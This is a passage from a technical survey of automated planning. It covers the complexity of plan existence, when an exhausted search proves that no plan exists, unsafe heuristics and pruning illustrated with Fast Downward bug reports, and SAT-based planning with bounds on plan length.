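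The common view is better founded when plans have to be short. Suppose we ask whether a task has a plan whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the task's size n, such as n². Such a plan is a short, quickly checkable proof of "yes", so the question is in NP. Bäckström and Jonsson note that it is NP-complete if checking a single action is easy. The opposite question, whether no such plan exists, is in coNP, the class of questions where every "no" answer has a short proof. Here, that proof is the plan itself. Most theorists expect NP and coNP to differ. If they do, some tasks with no such plan have no short proof that none exists.

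The difficulty also depends on how the user writes the length limit. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) notes that plan existence stays PSPACE-complete when the task includes a length limit written in binary. This is because a short binary number can set a very high limit. For example, 41 digits are enough for a limit of over a trillion steps, which would allow the counter's plan.

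In practice, a search for a plan may also find one early and stop, whereas an exhaustive search to prove that none exists has to account for every reachable state. But proving that no plan exists isn't always slower. In the parcel task, the search that proved variant 2 unsolvable had only four states to expand, while breadth-first search expanded seven before it found the plan for variant 1.

### Why some certificates must be long

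A plan serves as a certificate of solvability, and it would be convenient if every unsolvable task had an equally checkable certificate of reasonable length. Suppose it did. More precisely, suppose there were a polynomial p and a checking program with three properties:

- every unsolvable task of size n has a certificate no longer than p(n),
- the program checks certificates in polynomial time,
- it never accepts a certificate for a task that has a plan.

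If every unsolvable task had a short, quickly checkable proof that no plan exists, plan non-existence would be in NP. Plan non-existence is PSPACE-complete, so every question in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time and would therefore also be in NP. Since NP is contained in PSPACE, the two classes would be equal.

Hardly any theorist expects NP = PSPACE, though nobody has ruled it out. If the classes differ, no certificate format can give every unsolvable task a short, quickly checkable certificate. The same would be true of solvable tasks, because plan existence is also PSPACE-complete. The counter's plan is huge, but there is a short argument that a plan exists. If NP ≠ PSPACE, other solvable tasks have neither a short plan nor any other short, quickly checkable certificate.

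Bäckström and Jonsson state more generally that if NP and PSPACE differ, every PSPACE-complete problem has infinitely many instances in which each certificate is either too long or too slow to check. They take results on compressing very long plans to suggest that length is a real obstacle in planning.

The limit concerns certificates that are short compared with the task, so a certificate about as long as the search that produced it is always possible. Many unsolvable tasks also have short certificates. For the counter without action 40, the certificate can simply name the set of states in which digit 40 is 0. This set contains the initial state but no goal state, and it is inductive, meaning that no action leads out of it. A checker can confirm this by looking at 39 actions, without visiting any of the 550 billion states.

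### Planning languages beyond propositional STRIPS

The general action descriptions in a PDDL domain file use variables, as in "move from x to y". Erol and colleagues studied first-order STRIPS, which allows such variables. Variables make descriptions much more compact. For example, a relation with ten places yields 10¹⁰ possible facts in a world with ten objects. A state can therefore be exponentially larger than the description of the task, and the number of states can be exponential in the size of a state.

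Deciding whether a first-order planning task has a plan is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest questions a program can answer with an exponential amount of memory. The limits here no longer depend on an unproven assumption, because the space hierarchy theorem shows that programs can answer some questions with exponential memory that they cannot answer with polynomial memory. So no planner can decide every first-order task with polynomial memory. Not every unsolvable first-order task can have a short, quickly checkable certificate either, since that would put all of EXPSPACE inside NP.

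Fixing the domain file in advance removes the extra difficulty. Erol and colleagues show that plan existence is in PSPACE if only the objects, the initial state and the goal vary from task to task. An example is a warehouse that keeps the same rules and changes only the orders. The problem is still PSPACE-complete for some fixed sets of rules, such as those of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse worker pushes boxes to marked squares.

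A length limit can also make the question easier. In first-order STRIPS, the length of the shortest plan can be doubly exponential in the size of the task, but a limit written in binary restricts plans to at most exponential length. Erol and colleagues show that deciding whether a plan exists within the limit is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of questions where every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time. NEXPTIME lies inside EXPSPACE, and theorists expect it to be smaller, though nobody has proved this. In the blocks world, however, a length limit makes the question harder.

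#### When no program can always answer

Erol and colleagues also considered function symbols, which build names for new objects out of old ones. If wrapping a parcel p produces a new object box(p), the robot can wrap that too, giving box(box(p)), and so on. The number of objects is then infinite, and plan existence is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every task. This holds even if no action deletes a fact and each has at most one precondition. The proof uses an equivalence between planning without deletions and logic programming, the setting where Clark studied negation as failure.

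The question is still semidecidable, meaning that a program can recognise every solvable task. The program lists all finite sequences of actions and checks whether each is a plan. It eventually finds a plan if one exists, and otherwise runs forever.

No such program is possible for the unsolvable tasks. Suppose a planner could eventually recognise every unsolvable task and never called a solvable task unsolvable. We could run it alongside the program that lists action sequences. On every task, one of the two would stop with the right answer, so together they would decide plan existence, which is impossible. Any planner that is sound about unsolvability must therefore miss infinitely many unsolvable tasks. If it missed only finitely many, we could give it a list of those tasks, and it would then recognise every unsolvable task.

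The same reasoning applies to certificates. If every unsolvable task had a finite certificate, a program could recognise unsolvable tasks by trying all certificates in turn. No program can recognise all unsolvable tasks in these languages, so in any certificate format that a program can check reliably, some unsolvable tasks have no certificate. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that whether a plan exists up to a given length remains decidable even with function symbols, so a user can still get a definite answer to that question.

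#### Numbers

Numeric variables can have a similar effect. Suppose an action adds two litres to a tank of unlimited size, the tank starts empty and the goal is exactly seven litres. The reachable amounts are 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, so a forward search never runs out of states. A short argument can still prove that no plan exists in this example, because the amount is always even and seven is odd. *WORKSWORLD* (2026) notes that numbers also remove the limit on plan length that propositional planning provides.

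No method can find such an argument for every numeric task. In 2002, Malte Helmert proved that planning with numeric variables is undecidable even under severe restrictions. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) summarise the proof in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*. The proof translates simple programs that store numbers in registers into planning tasks. Each register becomes a numeric variable, and facts record which line of the program comes next. Two registers are enough to simulate any Turing machine, this time with unlimited memory. A planner that could decide every such task could therefore decide whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

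Later work has located the boundary between decidable and undecidable quite precisely for tasks in which actions add constants to variables and preconditions are linear comparisons. With one numeric variable and no facts, plan existence is decidable. *Planning over Integers* (Gnad and colleagues, 2023) showed that two numeric variables and a single fact make it undecidable. Helal and Lakemeyer then proved that it is decidable with two numeric variables and no facts. Their algorithm stores each infinite sequence of states, such as (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) and so on, as a single item, and they prove that it stops even when the goal is unreachable.

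*Planning over Integers* also shows how planning tasks can express the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. If a task starts from some positive whole number, allows only these steps and has 1 as its goal, proving it unsolvable would refute the conjecture.

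The difficulty depends on how variables depend on each other, as well as on how many there are. *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* proves that plan existence is in PSPACE if every numeric variable is a root of the causal graph, a diagram of the dependencies between variables. Plan existence is also decidable if every numeric variable is a leaf, meaning that no other variable depends on it.

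#### Hierarchies, uncertainty and knowledge

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the user specifies jobs to do, such as "deliver the parcel", and methods for breaking each job into smaller jobs and finally into actions. A report that no plan exists then means only that no sequence of actions follows from the methods, though another sequence might still deliver the parcel. The main complexity results go back to Erol, Hendler and Nau. In the summary by Aiello and Georgievski, plan existence is undecidable if methods may lead back to the same job and the order of jobs may be partly open. It is decidable if jobs must follow a strict order, or if no job can lead back to itself. It is also decidable if the planner may insert actions that no method calls for, and *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* derives an upper bound on the length of shortest solutions for this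 case.

Uncertainty makes planning harder, but the question of whether a plan exists can still be decidable. According to Helmert and Röger, when actions have several possible outcomes, this question is complete for exponential time if the agent always sees the current state, for exponential space if it sees nothing, and for doubly exponential time if it sees only part of the state.

Epistemic planning, where actions change what agents know, is undecidable in almost all its forms. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) settles the remaining case, in which actions change only knowledge and their preconditions can refer to what an agent knows about the facts but not to what it knows about another agent's knowledge. This case is also undecidable, except when there is a single agent that always knows what it doesn't know. Limiting the length of plans makes the problem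 decidable.

According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, temporal planning is undecidable when time is continuous, but becomes decidable if no action overlaps with another copy of itself.

### Worst-case results and individual tasks

Each of these theorems is about the hardest tasks in an infinite family, and none shows that a particular task is hard. The parcel task uses actions from a PSPACE-complete class, but its three variants have at most 24 permitted states, and a person can solve them on paper. Undecidable languages contain easy tasks too, as the seven-litre goal shows.

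Practical tasks are often easier than the worst case. Bäckström and Jonsson report that most benchmark problems for planners are NP-complete or tractable, and that many planners work well on them. Bylander suggests looking at average running times, and cites his earlier result that most tasks can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how they are distributed.

"Planning is PSPACE-complete" is a poor explanation of a particular timeout. The task may be one of the hard ones, or the planner may be missing a simple argument, as forward search does on the broken counter. If the actions fit one of the polynomial cases, a test designed for that case can determine whether a plan exists, even when a general planner runs out of time.

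## When an exhausted search is a proof

An exhausted search proves that a task has no plan if the search is complete. The argument has two premises:

1. If the task has a plan, this search returns one, given enough time and memory.
2. The search ran out of states to expand without returning a plan.

If both premises are true, no plan exists. The reasoning is simple, but it can be hard to show that both hold for a particular run of a program.

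For plain forward search, the first premise has a short proof. *State-Space Planning*, a textbook chapter, proves completeness by following an arbitrary plan action by action, and the same idea works for LaValle's template with its list and its record. Suppose the task has a plan that passes through the states s₀, s₁, ..., sₙ, from the initial state s₀ to a goal state sₙ. The search starts with s₀ on its list. When it expands any state sᵢ of the plan, it generates the next one, sᵢ₊₁. Either sᵢ₊₁ is new and goes on the list, or it is already in the record because it went on the list earlier. The list therefore can't become empty before the search reaches sₙ or another goal state. If the list becomes empty without success, the task has no plan.

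The proof relies on the search keeping every new state. If a planner discards even one state along a plan, it may never generate the states that follow. A planner whose published algorithm is complete can still discard new states, because the completeness proof may assume something untrue of the task, or because the program differs from the algorithm.

The second premise fails if the search ended for any reason other than running out of states. A timeout is the obvious case. A depth limit is harder to spot, because a program that treats every state at the limit as having no successors also ends with an empty list. The same can happen if a program drops states when memory runs low.

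### Soundness, completeness and stopping

A planner is sound about plans if every plan it returns is correct. Soundness, completeness and guaranteed termination are three separate properties. The table below compares five programs on classical planning tasks.

| Program | Are its plans always correct? | Does it find a plan if one exists? | Does it always stop? | Is its "no plan" a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
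| Forward search with a record of states | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trying all action sequences, shortest first | yes | yes | no | it never gives this answer |
| Enforced hill-climbing (described below) | yes | not always | yes | only on some tasks |
| Printing "no plan" for every task | yes | no | yes | no |
| Planning as if no action made a fact false | no | it returns a sequence that may not work | yes | yes |

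A program that always prints "no plan" is sound about plans because it never returns a wrong one. Soundness about plans is therefore no evidence that a planner is right when it reports that no plan exists.

The program in the last row has the opposite strengths. It ignores every delete effect, so facts never become false. For variant 2, where the parcel may never enter room B, it returns "pick up, move to B, move to C, drop", which breaks that constraint. But as long as preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, every plan for the real task also works in this simplified one. So if the program finds no plan, the real task has none.

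A full record of visited states guarantees that a search stops, but it can take up a lot of memory. *State-Space Planning* describes a method that uses less memory for depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before trying another. The program stores only the states on the current path and abandons the path when a state repeats. The search always stops, because every endless path must repeat a state. It also still finds a plan if one exists, because a shortest plan never repeats a state.

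A pruning technique is a rule for cutting off parts of the search. The chapter calls such a rule "safe" if it never removes every plan, though it may remove most of them. For example, if two action sequences lead to the same state, the planner can drop either one, because any continuation that works after one also works after the other.

### Safe and unsafe heuristics

Many planners discard a state if its heuristic value is infinite. This preserves completeness if the heuristic is safe, meaning it assigns infinity only to dead ends.

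A safe heuristic can still be inaccurate. If a state is four steps from the goal and the heuristic gives it a value of 400, the search may take longer to reach that state, but the state stays on the list. The heuristic may also give dead ends finite values. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) introduced a widely used heuristic that ignores delete effects, finds a plan for this simplified problem (a relaxed plan), and counts its actions. If there is no relaxed plan, there is no real plan, so an infinite value is always correct.

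This heuristic can miss dead ends, as variant 2 shows. Suppose the task has a fact "the gripper is empty", which picking up the parcel makes false and which moving into B requires. Without delete effects, this fact stays true after the parcel is picked up, so the relaxed plan carries the parcel through B. The initial state gets a value of 4, although every state in variant 2 is a dead end. The search can still prove the task unsolvable, but only by exhausting the four reachable states.

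An unsafe heuristic might look up the robot's distance to C in a table made before the building had rooms D and E. If the heuristic returns infinity for any room missing from the table, the search on variant 3 discards every state with the robot in D or E. The search then runs out of states after expanding the same four as the valid proof for variant 2, so the mistake can't be detected from the number of states expanded.

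The loss of completeness here comes from the configuration, since the user can choose another heuristic, but it may appear only on certain tasks. For example, the outdated table is harmless in a building without D and E.

### Helpful actions and other pruning rules

The planner FF, short for Fast-Forward, also uses the relaxed plan to decide which actions to try. An applicable action is helpful if it makes true at least one of the facts that the relaxed plan needs to achieve in its first step. Expanding only helpful actions can save a lot of work, but it may exclude every real plan from the search.

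This can happen on variant 3. At the start, the shortest relaxed plan runs through B, so the helpful actions are picking up the parcel and moving to B. Moving to D is not helpful, but that does no harm yet. Once the robot holds the parcel in A, there are two relaxed plans of equal length:

- Move to D, E and C, then drop the parcel. The helpful action is moving to D, which leads to a real plan.
- Drop the parcel in A so that the gripper becomes "empty", move to B and C, then drop the parcel in C. This works only because the relaxed task treats the parcel as still in the gripper. The helpful action is dropping the parcel in A, which returns the search to its start.

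When several actions achieve the same fact, FF chooses the one whose preconditions are easiest to reach by Hoffmann and Nebel's measure. On this task the two routes tie. If FF chooses the route through B, a search that uses only helpful actions runs out of states to expand after visiting four. Whether this search finds the plan can therefore depend on an arbitrary detail, such as the order in which the program stores its actions.

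The loss again comes from the configuration, and a planner can avoid it by trying helpful actions first and keeping the others for later. Fast Downward has its own version of helpful actions, called preferred operators, and can either try them first or prune all other actions. In *Variants of Enforced Hill Climbing*, a bachelor's thesis that compares FF's search method with Fast Downward's, Kaynar (2026) points out that pruning with preferred operators can remove every plan even on tasks without dead ends. Variant 3 is such a task, because the robot can undo every action.

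Other pruning rules carry the same risk. The original STRIPS program worked only on the preconditions of the action it had chosen last, and never reconsidered an action once its preconditions held. *State-Space Planning* notes that STRIPS therefore can't swap the values of two variables. Suppose x is 1, y is 2 and a third variable z is available. To give x the value 2, STRIPS copies y into x, which overwrites the only 1. A complete planner would first copy x into z, but nothing in the goal "x is 2" leads STRIPS to do that. The rule is part of the algorithm and can't be turned off, but it makes STRIPS miss plans only on tasks where achieving one goal destroys something that another goal needs.

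### Enforced hill-climbing

FF's main search method loses completeness in a different way. Enforced hill-climbing works as follows:

1. Start in the initial state.
2. Run a breadth-first search from the current state until it finds a state with a strictly lower heuristic value.
3. Move to that state, add the actions that lead there to the plan, and forget the rest of the search.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the current state is a goal state. If a breadth-first search runs out of states, report failure.

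The method never removes an action once it is in the plan. On variant 3, with the heuristic that counts the parcel's moves to C, this causes no problem. Picking up the parcel lowers the heuristic value from 4 to 3. Moving to D leaves it at 3, so the breadth-first search continues to E, where the value is 2. The robot then moves to C and drops the parcel.

Suppose there is also a one-way hatch from A to a room F, which shares a wall with C but has no exit. The heuristic treats the wall as a doorway, so it assigns a value of 2 to the state where the robot is in F with the parcel. From A, the search finds this state before it reaches E, commits to it, and can't get out. The plan through D and E still exists, but the method can no longer find it.

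Hoffmann and Nebel proved that enforced hill-climbing always finds a plan if the task has no dead ends, the heuristic always returns a whole number, and only goal states have the value 0. If a breadth-first search from some state s fails to find a state with a lower value, it has explored every state reachable from s. None of them is a goal state, since a goal state would have had a lower value, so s must be a dead end.

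The proof also implies that if the method fails in its first breadth-first search, the initial state is a dead end and the task is unsolvable. If it fails later, this proves only that it reached a dead end, possibly through a bad choice. If every action can be undone, a failure at any point proves the task unsolvable, because a solvable task would have no dead ends. The robot could always return to the start and follow the plan from there.

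Whether enforced hill-climbing loses completeness depends on the task. Platnick, Tomasz and colleagues (2025), in *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions*, note that dead ends cause no trouble if the heuristic recognises all of them, because the search then never enters one. In one of their two benchmark collections, enforced hill-climbing solved on average about 400 of 420 tasks from domains without unrecognised dead ends, but only about 42 of 90 from the three domains that have them. Dead ends may not explain the whole difference, since each run had a ten-minute limit and the domains differ in other ways.

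Hoffmann and Nebel proved that checking in advance whether a task has dead ends is PSPACE-complete, just like deciding whether a plan exists. Quicker tests can recognise some tasks without dead ends, for example by checking that each action has an inverse. These tests are too strict for some domains, such as Tireworld, where some actions have no inverse but there are no dead ends and the method works very well.

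#### FF's second search

Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF, therefore tries hill-climbing first and runs a complete heuristic search if that fails. FF discards the partial plan and starts the second search from the initial state, because the state where hill-climbing got stuck may be a dead end. *How FF Works*, a short guide to the program, reproduces the message FF prints when it switches: "Enforced Hill-climbing failed ! switching to Best-first Search now."

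Only exhausting the second search proves that no plan exists, since the first, hill-climbing, can fail even when there is one. Hoffmann and Nebel chose this arrangement because hill-climbing usually fails quickly when it fails, so trying it first takes little extra time. They had also tried restarting it with random choices, but found no task in their test domains where a restart did significantly better than the attempt before it.

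According to *How FF Works*, the best-first search that FF falls back on is too inefficient for larger problems. On those, FF may time out after its first search fails inconclusively, and neither result proves that no plan exists.

### A solvable Blocksworld task without a solution

In Blocksworld, a robot arm can undo every move, so a failure of enforced hill-climbing (EHC) should prove that no plan exists. In January 2026, Dawson Tomasz reported a small Blocksworld task that has a plan but on which Fast Downward's version of EHC failed (Fast Downward issue tracker, issue 1196, *EHC can fail to find a solution on undirected state spaces*).

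Tomasz attributed the failure to the planner's record of states. FF's hill-climbing starts each breadth-first search with an empty record, whereas Fast Downward keeps a single record for the whole run and never expands a state twice. That is harmless in ordinary forward search, where every recorded state stays on the list of states to expand until the search expands it. But hill-climbing discards this list whenever it moves to a better state, and it may later need to go back through a state it has already recorded.

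Kaynar gives an example with six states in which every move can be reversed. Its main part looks like this, with heuristic values in brackets:

start (4) – junction (2) – next to the goal (2) – goal (0)

The junction also leads to a side state with a value of 1. The search moves from the start to the junction, then to the side state because that state has a lower value. To reach the goal, it would have to return to the junction, but the junction is already in the record. The only other route from the side state leads through the sixth state to the start, which is also in the record. With no new states to visit, the search fails. With an empty record, it would return through the junction and reach the goal, using five actions in total.

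Malte Helmert, Fast Downward's original author, confirmed that the planner failed on Tomasz's task. He thought the explanation made sense but had not checked it. He also pointed out that the program had reported only that the search stopped without finding a solution, not that none exists. Platnick and colleagues, including Tomasz, describe the same problem in their paper. They avoided it in their experiments by writing a new version that starts each breadth-first search with an empty record.

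The developers already knew about the difference. *Make EHC Implementation Consistent with FF*, an issue from 2016, included a patch that would let users choose between the two behaviours, but the developers rejected the patch. In the 2026 discussion, Helmert wrote that they might have acted differently if they had known that the single record causes this extra form of incompleteness. They decided to keep the behaviour for now, rename the method "lazy_ehc" and document the consequences.

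Keeping a single record for the whole run has practical advantages, although the search's failures then prove less. In Kaynar's experiments, the single-record version solved 1,279 tasks in an average of 0.20 seconds, while the version that starts afresh solved 1,037 in an average of 0.57 seconds. It is less clear how often the single record blocks a plan. One table lists 574 inconclusive failures for it and 487 for the other version, but a later table gives only 474 for what appears to be nearly the same setting.

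The method loses completeness here because of how Fast Downward implements it, and no setting could prevent this at the time of Tomasz's report. Hoffmann and Nebel's proof applies to Blocksworld, but Fast Downward was running a different algorithm under the same name.

### A heuristic that rejects the goal

A landmark heuristic in Fast Downward turned out to be unsafe on certain tasks. Issue 247, *LM heuristic crashes and/or wrongly reports dead ends* (Helmert 2011), describes a task on which the planner exhausted its search when it used this heuristic together with the FF heuristic, but found a plan with the FF heuristic alone.

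A landmark is a fact that every plan must make true at some point. A landmark heuristic estimates the distance to the goal from the landmarks that a plan still has to reach, and may also use information about their order. The failures occurred on tasks with derived variables, whose values follow from other facts by a rule. In September 2024, two developers explained the error with a task that has three variables, A, D and G. One can read them as follows:

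- A: the switch is on.
- D: the lamp is lit. This is derived, and is true exactly when A is true.
- G: the robot has taken a photo. This is the goal.

Everything is false at the start. One action turns the switch on. The other takes the photo, which requires that the lamp is lit and that there is no photo yet. The plan is to turn on the switch and then take the photo.

The heuristic assumed that A must be true in the step before D first becomes true. That is wrong, because the lamp lights up in the same state in which the switch goes on. The error then spread as follows:

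1. After the first action, A and D are both true. The program marked A as reached, but not D, because it had not recorded A as reached in an earlier state.
2. After the second action, G is true as well. The program did not mark G as reached, because D was still missing from its records.
3. Since it treated G as a future landmark, it concluded that G would first have to be false again. No action makes G false, so it gave the state an infinite value.

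That state is the goal state. A search that discards states with infinite values never takes it off the list to test it, so the search runs out of states without reporting a plan, even though it has already found a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

The planner's documentation had included a warning in 2011 that the heuristic might be unsafe on tasks with derived variables. But the heuristic's code declared it safe, so the search code could not detect the problem. Helmert noted that a search combining a safe heuristic with an unsafe one should still be safe, presumably because it can ignore dead-end verdicts from the unsafe one. That protection failed here because the unsafe heuristic was declared safe.

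By 2024, the developers could no longer reproduce the failure, although nobody had corrected the wrong orderings. A rewrite of the landmark-tracking code had removed the check that turned those orderings into false dead ends. One developer warned that the planner would probably find the task unsolvable again if a planned improvement was added before the orderings were fixed. A passing test therefore doesn't show that the heuristic is safe.

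#### A report without a known cause

In 2023 a user, Kumar, reported similar behaviour in *Lama first configuration unable to find a solution*. In the posted task, a robot has to put two objects into a bucket. It can do this in eight actions, by going to each object, grasping it, going to the bucket and putting it in. The lama-first configuration, which uses a landmark heuristic, printed "Completely explored state space -- no solution!". Another configuration found a plan, and so did a version of lama-first in which the landmark heuristic no longer guided the search directly.

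Clemens Büchner, one of the developers, first suspected issue 247. He then found that three newer releases solved the task with lama-first. Kumar had been using release 20.06, which Büchner could not easily build on his computer. Büchner named a different issue, already fixed, as the most likely explanation, but nobody confirmed it.

Kumar could tell that the message was wrong because he had a plan from another configuration, and one plan refutes any number of exhausted searches. A second configuration that also finds nothing is weaker evidence, since both may share the faulty code. On a small task, repeating the search with no heuristic and no pruning is a better check because it removes most of the ways a planner can discard a state by mistake.

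### Searches that never run out

Some search methods can't produce an exhausted search. A restarting random walk, for example, takes up to ℓ random actions from the initial state and then starts again. Platnick and colleagues show that if each walk reaches the goal with probability p > 0, the method generates at most ℓ/p + 1 states on average before it succeeds.

On variant 1, where the parcel may pass through B, a walk of four steps follows the shortest plan with probability ½ × ½ × ⅓ × ½ = 1/24. The expected number of states is therefore at most 97. The chance that 100 such walks all fail is about 1.4%. On variant 2, p is zero, and the program runs until someone stops it.

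For a task with finitely many states, the user can switch to an exhaustive search. A motion planner usually can't do this because it looks for a path through a continuous space, such as all the positions a robot arm's joints can take, which has infinitely many points. Many motion planners sample this space at random. In the rapidly-exploring random tree, which LaValle introduced in 1998, the planner repeatedly picks a random point, finds the nearest point it has already reached, and extends the path from there a short distance towards the random point if no obstacle blocks the move.

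Such methods are often probabilistically complete, which means that if there is a path with some room to spare on all sides, the probability that the planner has found one tends to 1 as it takes more samples. This is weaker than completeness because it doesn't set a time by which the planner must succeed. If there is no path, the planner never runs out of points to sample.

The number of samples a planner needs depends on the space. Suppose every path leads through a narrow gap, and the planner must pick at least one point from a region that makes up 1/10,000 of the space. The chance that n independent samples all miss this region is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 37% for 10,000 samples and 0.7% for 50,000. If the region is ten times smaller, 50,000 samples all miss it about 61% of the time. A user who doesn't know how narrow the gap might be can't turn the number of failed samples into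 a probability that no path exists.

A planner can divide the space into a finite grid and search all of it. If the search finds no path, none exists along the grid, but there may still be one through a gap that falls between the grid points.

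## Searches limited by plan length

A planner can also fix a plan length and check whether the task has a plan of that length. If there is none, it tries a greater length. Each failure proves that no plan of that length exists, but it doesn't rule out longer plans. To conclude that no plan exists at all, the planner needs a valid reason to stop trying greater lengths.

### Planning as satisfiability

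Henry Kautz and Bart Selman introduced the best-known method of this kind, planning as satisfiability, in 1992. For a chosen length k, the planner builds a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when the task has a plan of k steps. A SAT solver then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

Facts change over time, so the formula has a separate variable for each fact at each moment, and one for each action at each step. For variant 3 of the parcel task, the one with the detour, and k = 5, there are 11 facts at six moments and 20 actions at five steps, which makes 166 variables. Suda (2014), in *Property Directed Reachability for Automated Planning*, writes the formula as

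Fₖ = I ∧ T⁽⁰⁾ ∧ T⁽¹⁾ ∧ … ∧ T⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ ∧ G⁽ᵏ⁾.

I describes the initial state, G⁽ᵏ⁾ requires the goal at time k, and T⁽ⁱ⁾ links time i to time i + 1. In a simple version, T⁽ⁱ⁾ imposes four conditions:

- The chosen action's preconditions are true at time i.
- Its effects are true at time i + 1.
- Every fact that the action doesn't mention in its effects keeps its value.
- The plan chooses at least one action.

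Without the last condition, the solver could choose no action and change the facts at will.

For variant 3 and k = 4, the contradiction is easy to find by hand. The parcel must be on the floor of C at time 4, so the robot must hold it in C by time 3, in E by time 2, in D by time 1 and in A at time 0. But at time 0 the parcel is on the floor. With k = 5, the robot has one more step in which to pick up the parcel, so the formula is satisfiable, and the planner reads the plan off the true action variables.

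For variant 2, both formulas are unsatisfiable. The parcel can't get past B for any k, but the solver gets one formula at a time, and each refutation covers only its own k. Without a stopping rule, the planner goes on to k = 6, 7, 8 and so on until it runs out of time.

The meaning of k also depends on the encoding. The formula above covers only plans of exactly k steps. If the only action flips a switch, which starts off and must end on, there are plans of one, three and five steps but none of two. Planners can avoid this problem by adding an action that does nothing, which pads shorter plans to length k. Other encodings allow several independent actions in one step, such as loading two trucks at once, so a plan of three steps may contain thirty actions. Two planners that report "no plan within 10 steps" may therefore have ruled out different sets of plans.

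### From a limit to a full proof

Variant 2 has eight permitted states, and a shortest plan never repeats a state, so ruling out every plan length up to 7 is enough to prove that no plan exists. Abdulaziz, Norrish and Gretton call a sufficient length like this a completeness threshold in *Formally Verified Algorithms for Upper-Bounding State Space Diameters*.

The threshold that a planner can justify depends on what it knows about the task:

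| What the planner knows about variant 2 | Sufficient length |
|---|---|
| There are seven facts, each true or false | 127 |
| The robot and the parcel are each in exactly one place | 11 |
| The parcel is also never in B | 7 |
| Only four states are reachable from the start | 3 |

A planner that has the information in the last row does not need the bound, because listing the four reachable states proves that no plan exists.

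If we know only that a task has n facts, the sufficient length is 2ⁿ − 1, and the binary counter shows that no smaller number works for all tasks. At 40 facts, the last formula would contain more than a trillion copies of T, so the bound is useless for most real tasks.

Most tasks have much shorter plans than the counter. A better threshold is the diameter of the state space, which is the length of the longest shortest path between any two states where one is reachable from the other. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) notes that the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state, is also a valid threshold but can be exponentially larger than the diameter. With 40 independent switches, for example, any setting is at most 40 flips away from any other, so the diameter is 40, but a path can visit all 2⁴⁰ settings without repeating one.

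Computing these numbers for a whole task can be harder than solving it. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* reports that existing methods for the recurrence diameter take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Practical methods therefore divide the task into parts, bound each part and combine the results.

### Bounds from the parts of a task

Rintanen and Gretton (2013), in *Computing Upper Bounds on Lengths of Transition Sequences*, group facts together if they depend on each other, directly or through other facts. Their example is a delivery task with one package, one plane that serves three airports, and one truck in each of three cities. It has 19 facts, so the simple bound is 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 steps. The vehicles can move wherever the package is, so they form separate parts, and the bound follows in three steps:

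1. The package is always in one of ten places (six locations and four vehicles), so loading and unloading it takes at most nine actions.
2. Two flights and one drive per truck are enough to bring all the vehicles to any required positions, which makes five moves.
3. Each of the nine package actions may need up to five vehicle moves before it, so a shortest plan has at most 9 × (5 + 1) = 54 actions.

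The hardest delivery in this example takes 12 actions, so the bound of 54 is loose, but a SAT planner can check that many steps.

The parcel task shows how a constraint can remove the method's advantage over counting states. In variant 1, the robot can move whether or not it holds the parcel. The plan needs at most three parcel actions, each preceded by up to two moves, which gives a bound of 9, compared with 11 from counting states. In variant 2, the robot may enter B only with an empty gripper, so its movements depend on the parcel, and the parcel's position depends on the robot. The method can't separate them into parts, so the planner has to count states again. Rintanen and Gretton likewise attribute their success on delivery tasks to the fact that vehicles have no capacity limits and packages do not affect them.

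The method was tested on tasks from the planning competitions of 1998 to 2011. It gave bounds of at most 2,500 steps for 69 tasks in eight domains, and 30 of those tasks came from one trivial domain. The cutoff was 2,500 because Mp, a leading SAT-based planner, could routinely solve problems of that length in under half an hour. The method found no useful bound for Blocksworld, although simple bounds proportional to the number of blocks are known.

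Upper bounds on plan length helped settle whether a known plan for one rover task was optimal, a question open since the 2006 competition. The answer depended on proving that certain other tasks had no plan. The hardest of these had eleven goals and a bound of 3,486 steps, and a proof for that length would have taken days. Rintanen and Gretton instead added goals one at a time, always choosing the one that kept the bound lowest. With four goals the bound was 730 steps, and the planner Mp proved within hours that no plan achieves those four. Any plan for all eleven goals would also achieve those four, so the full task had no plan either.

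A bound that is too low can make a planner declare a solvable task unsolvable. If a faulty method gave variant 3 a bound of 4, the planner would rule out plans of up to four steps and wrongly conclude that no plan exists. Such errors are easy to make. Rintanen and Gretton describe a task with two binary counters, in which every step of one forces the other to count through all its values. If the analysis ignores one kind of dependency, it adds the counters' bounds when it should multiply them. With ten digits in each counter, the resulting bound is a few thousand steps, but the plan needs over a million.

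This is a good reason to have a computer check the mathematics, as Abdulaziz, Gretton and Norrish (2017) did in *A State-Space Acyclicity Property for Exponentially Tighter Plan Length Bounds*. Their method uses parts of a task that can't return to an earlier state. For example, if a fuel tank can't be refilled, the planner can bound the number of steps at each fuel level and add the bounds together. On a range of benchmarks, their bounds were exponentially tighter than earlier ones.

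Abdulaziz and Berger (2021), in *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths*, improved the bounds further by computing the recurrence diameter exactly. Even deciding whether a path of a given length exists can take exponential time when the task description is compact, so they compute the recurrence diameter only for small parts of the task, where it is feasible.

### Graphplan's stopping test

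Graphplan doesn't need a bound on plan length in advance. As Blum and Furst (1997) explain in *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis*, it looks for a plan of one step, then two, and so on, and stops when it can show that allowing more steps won't produce a plan. A step may contain several independent actions.

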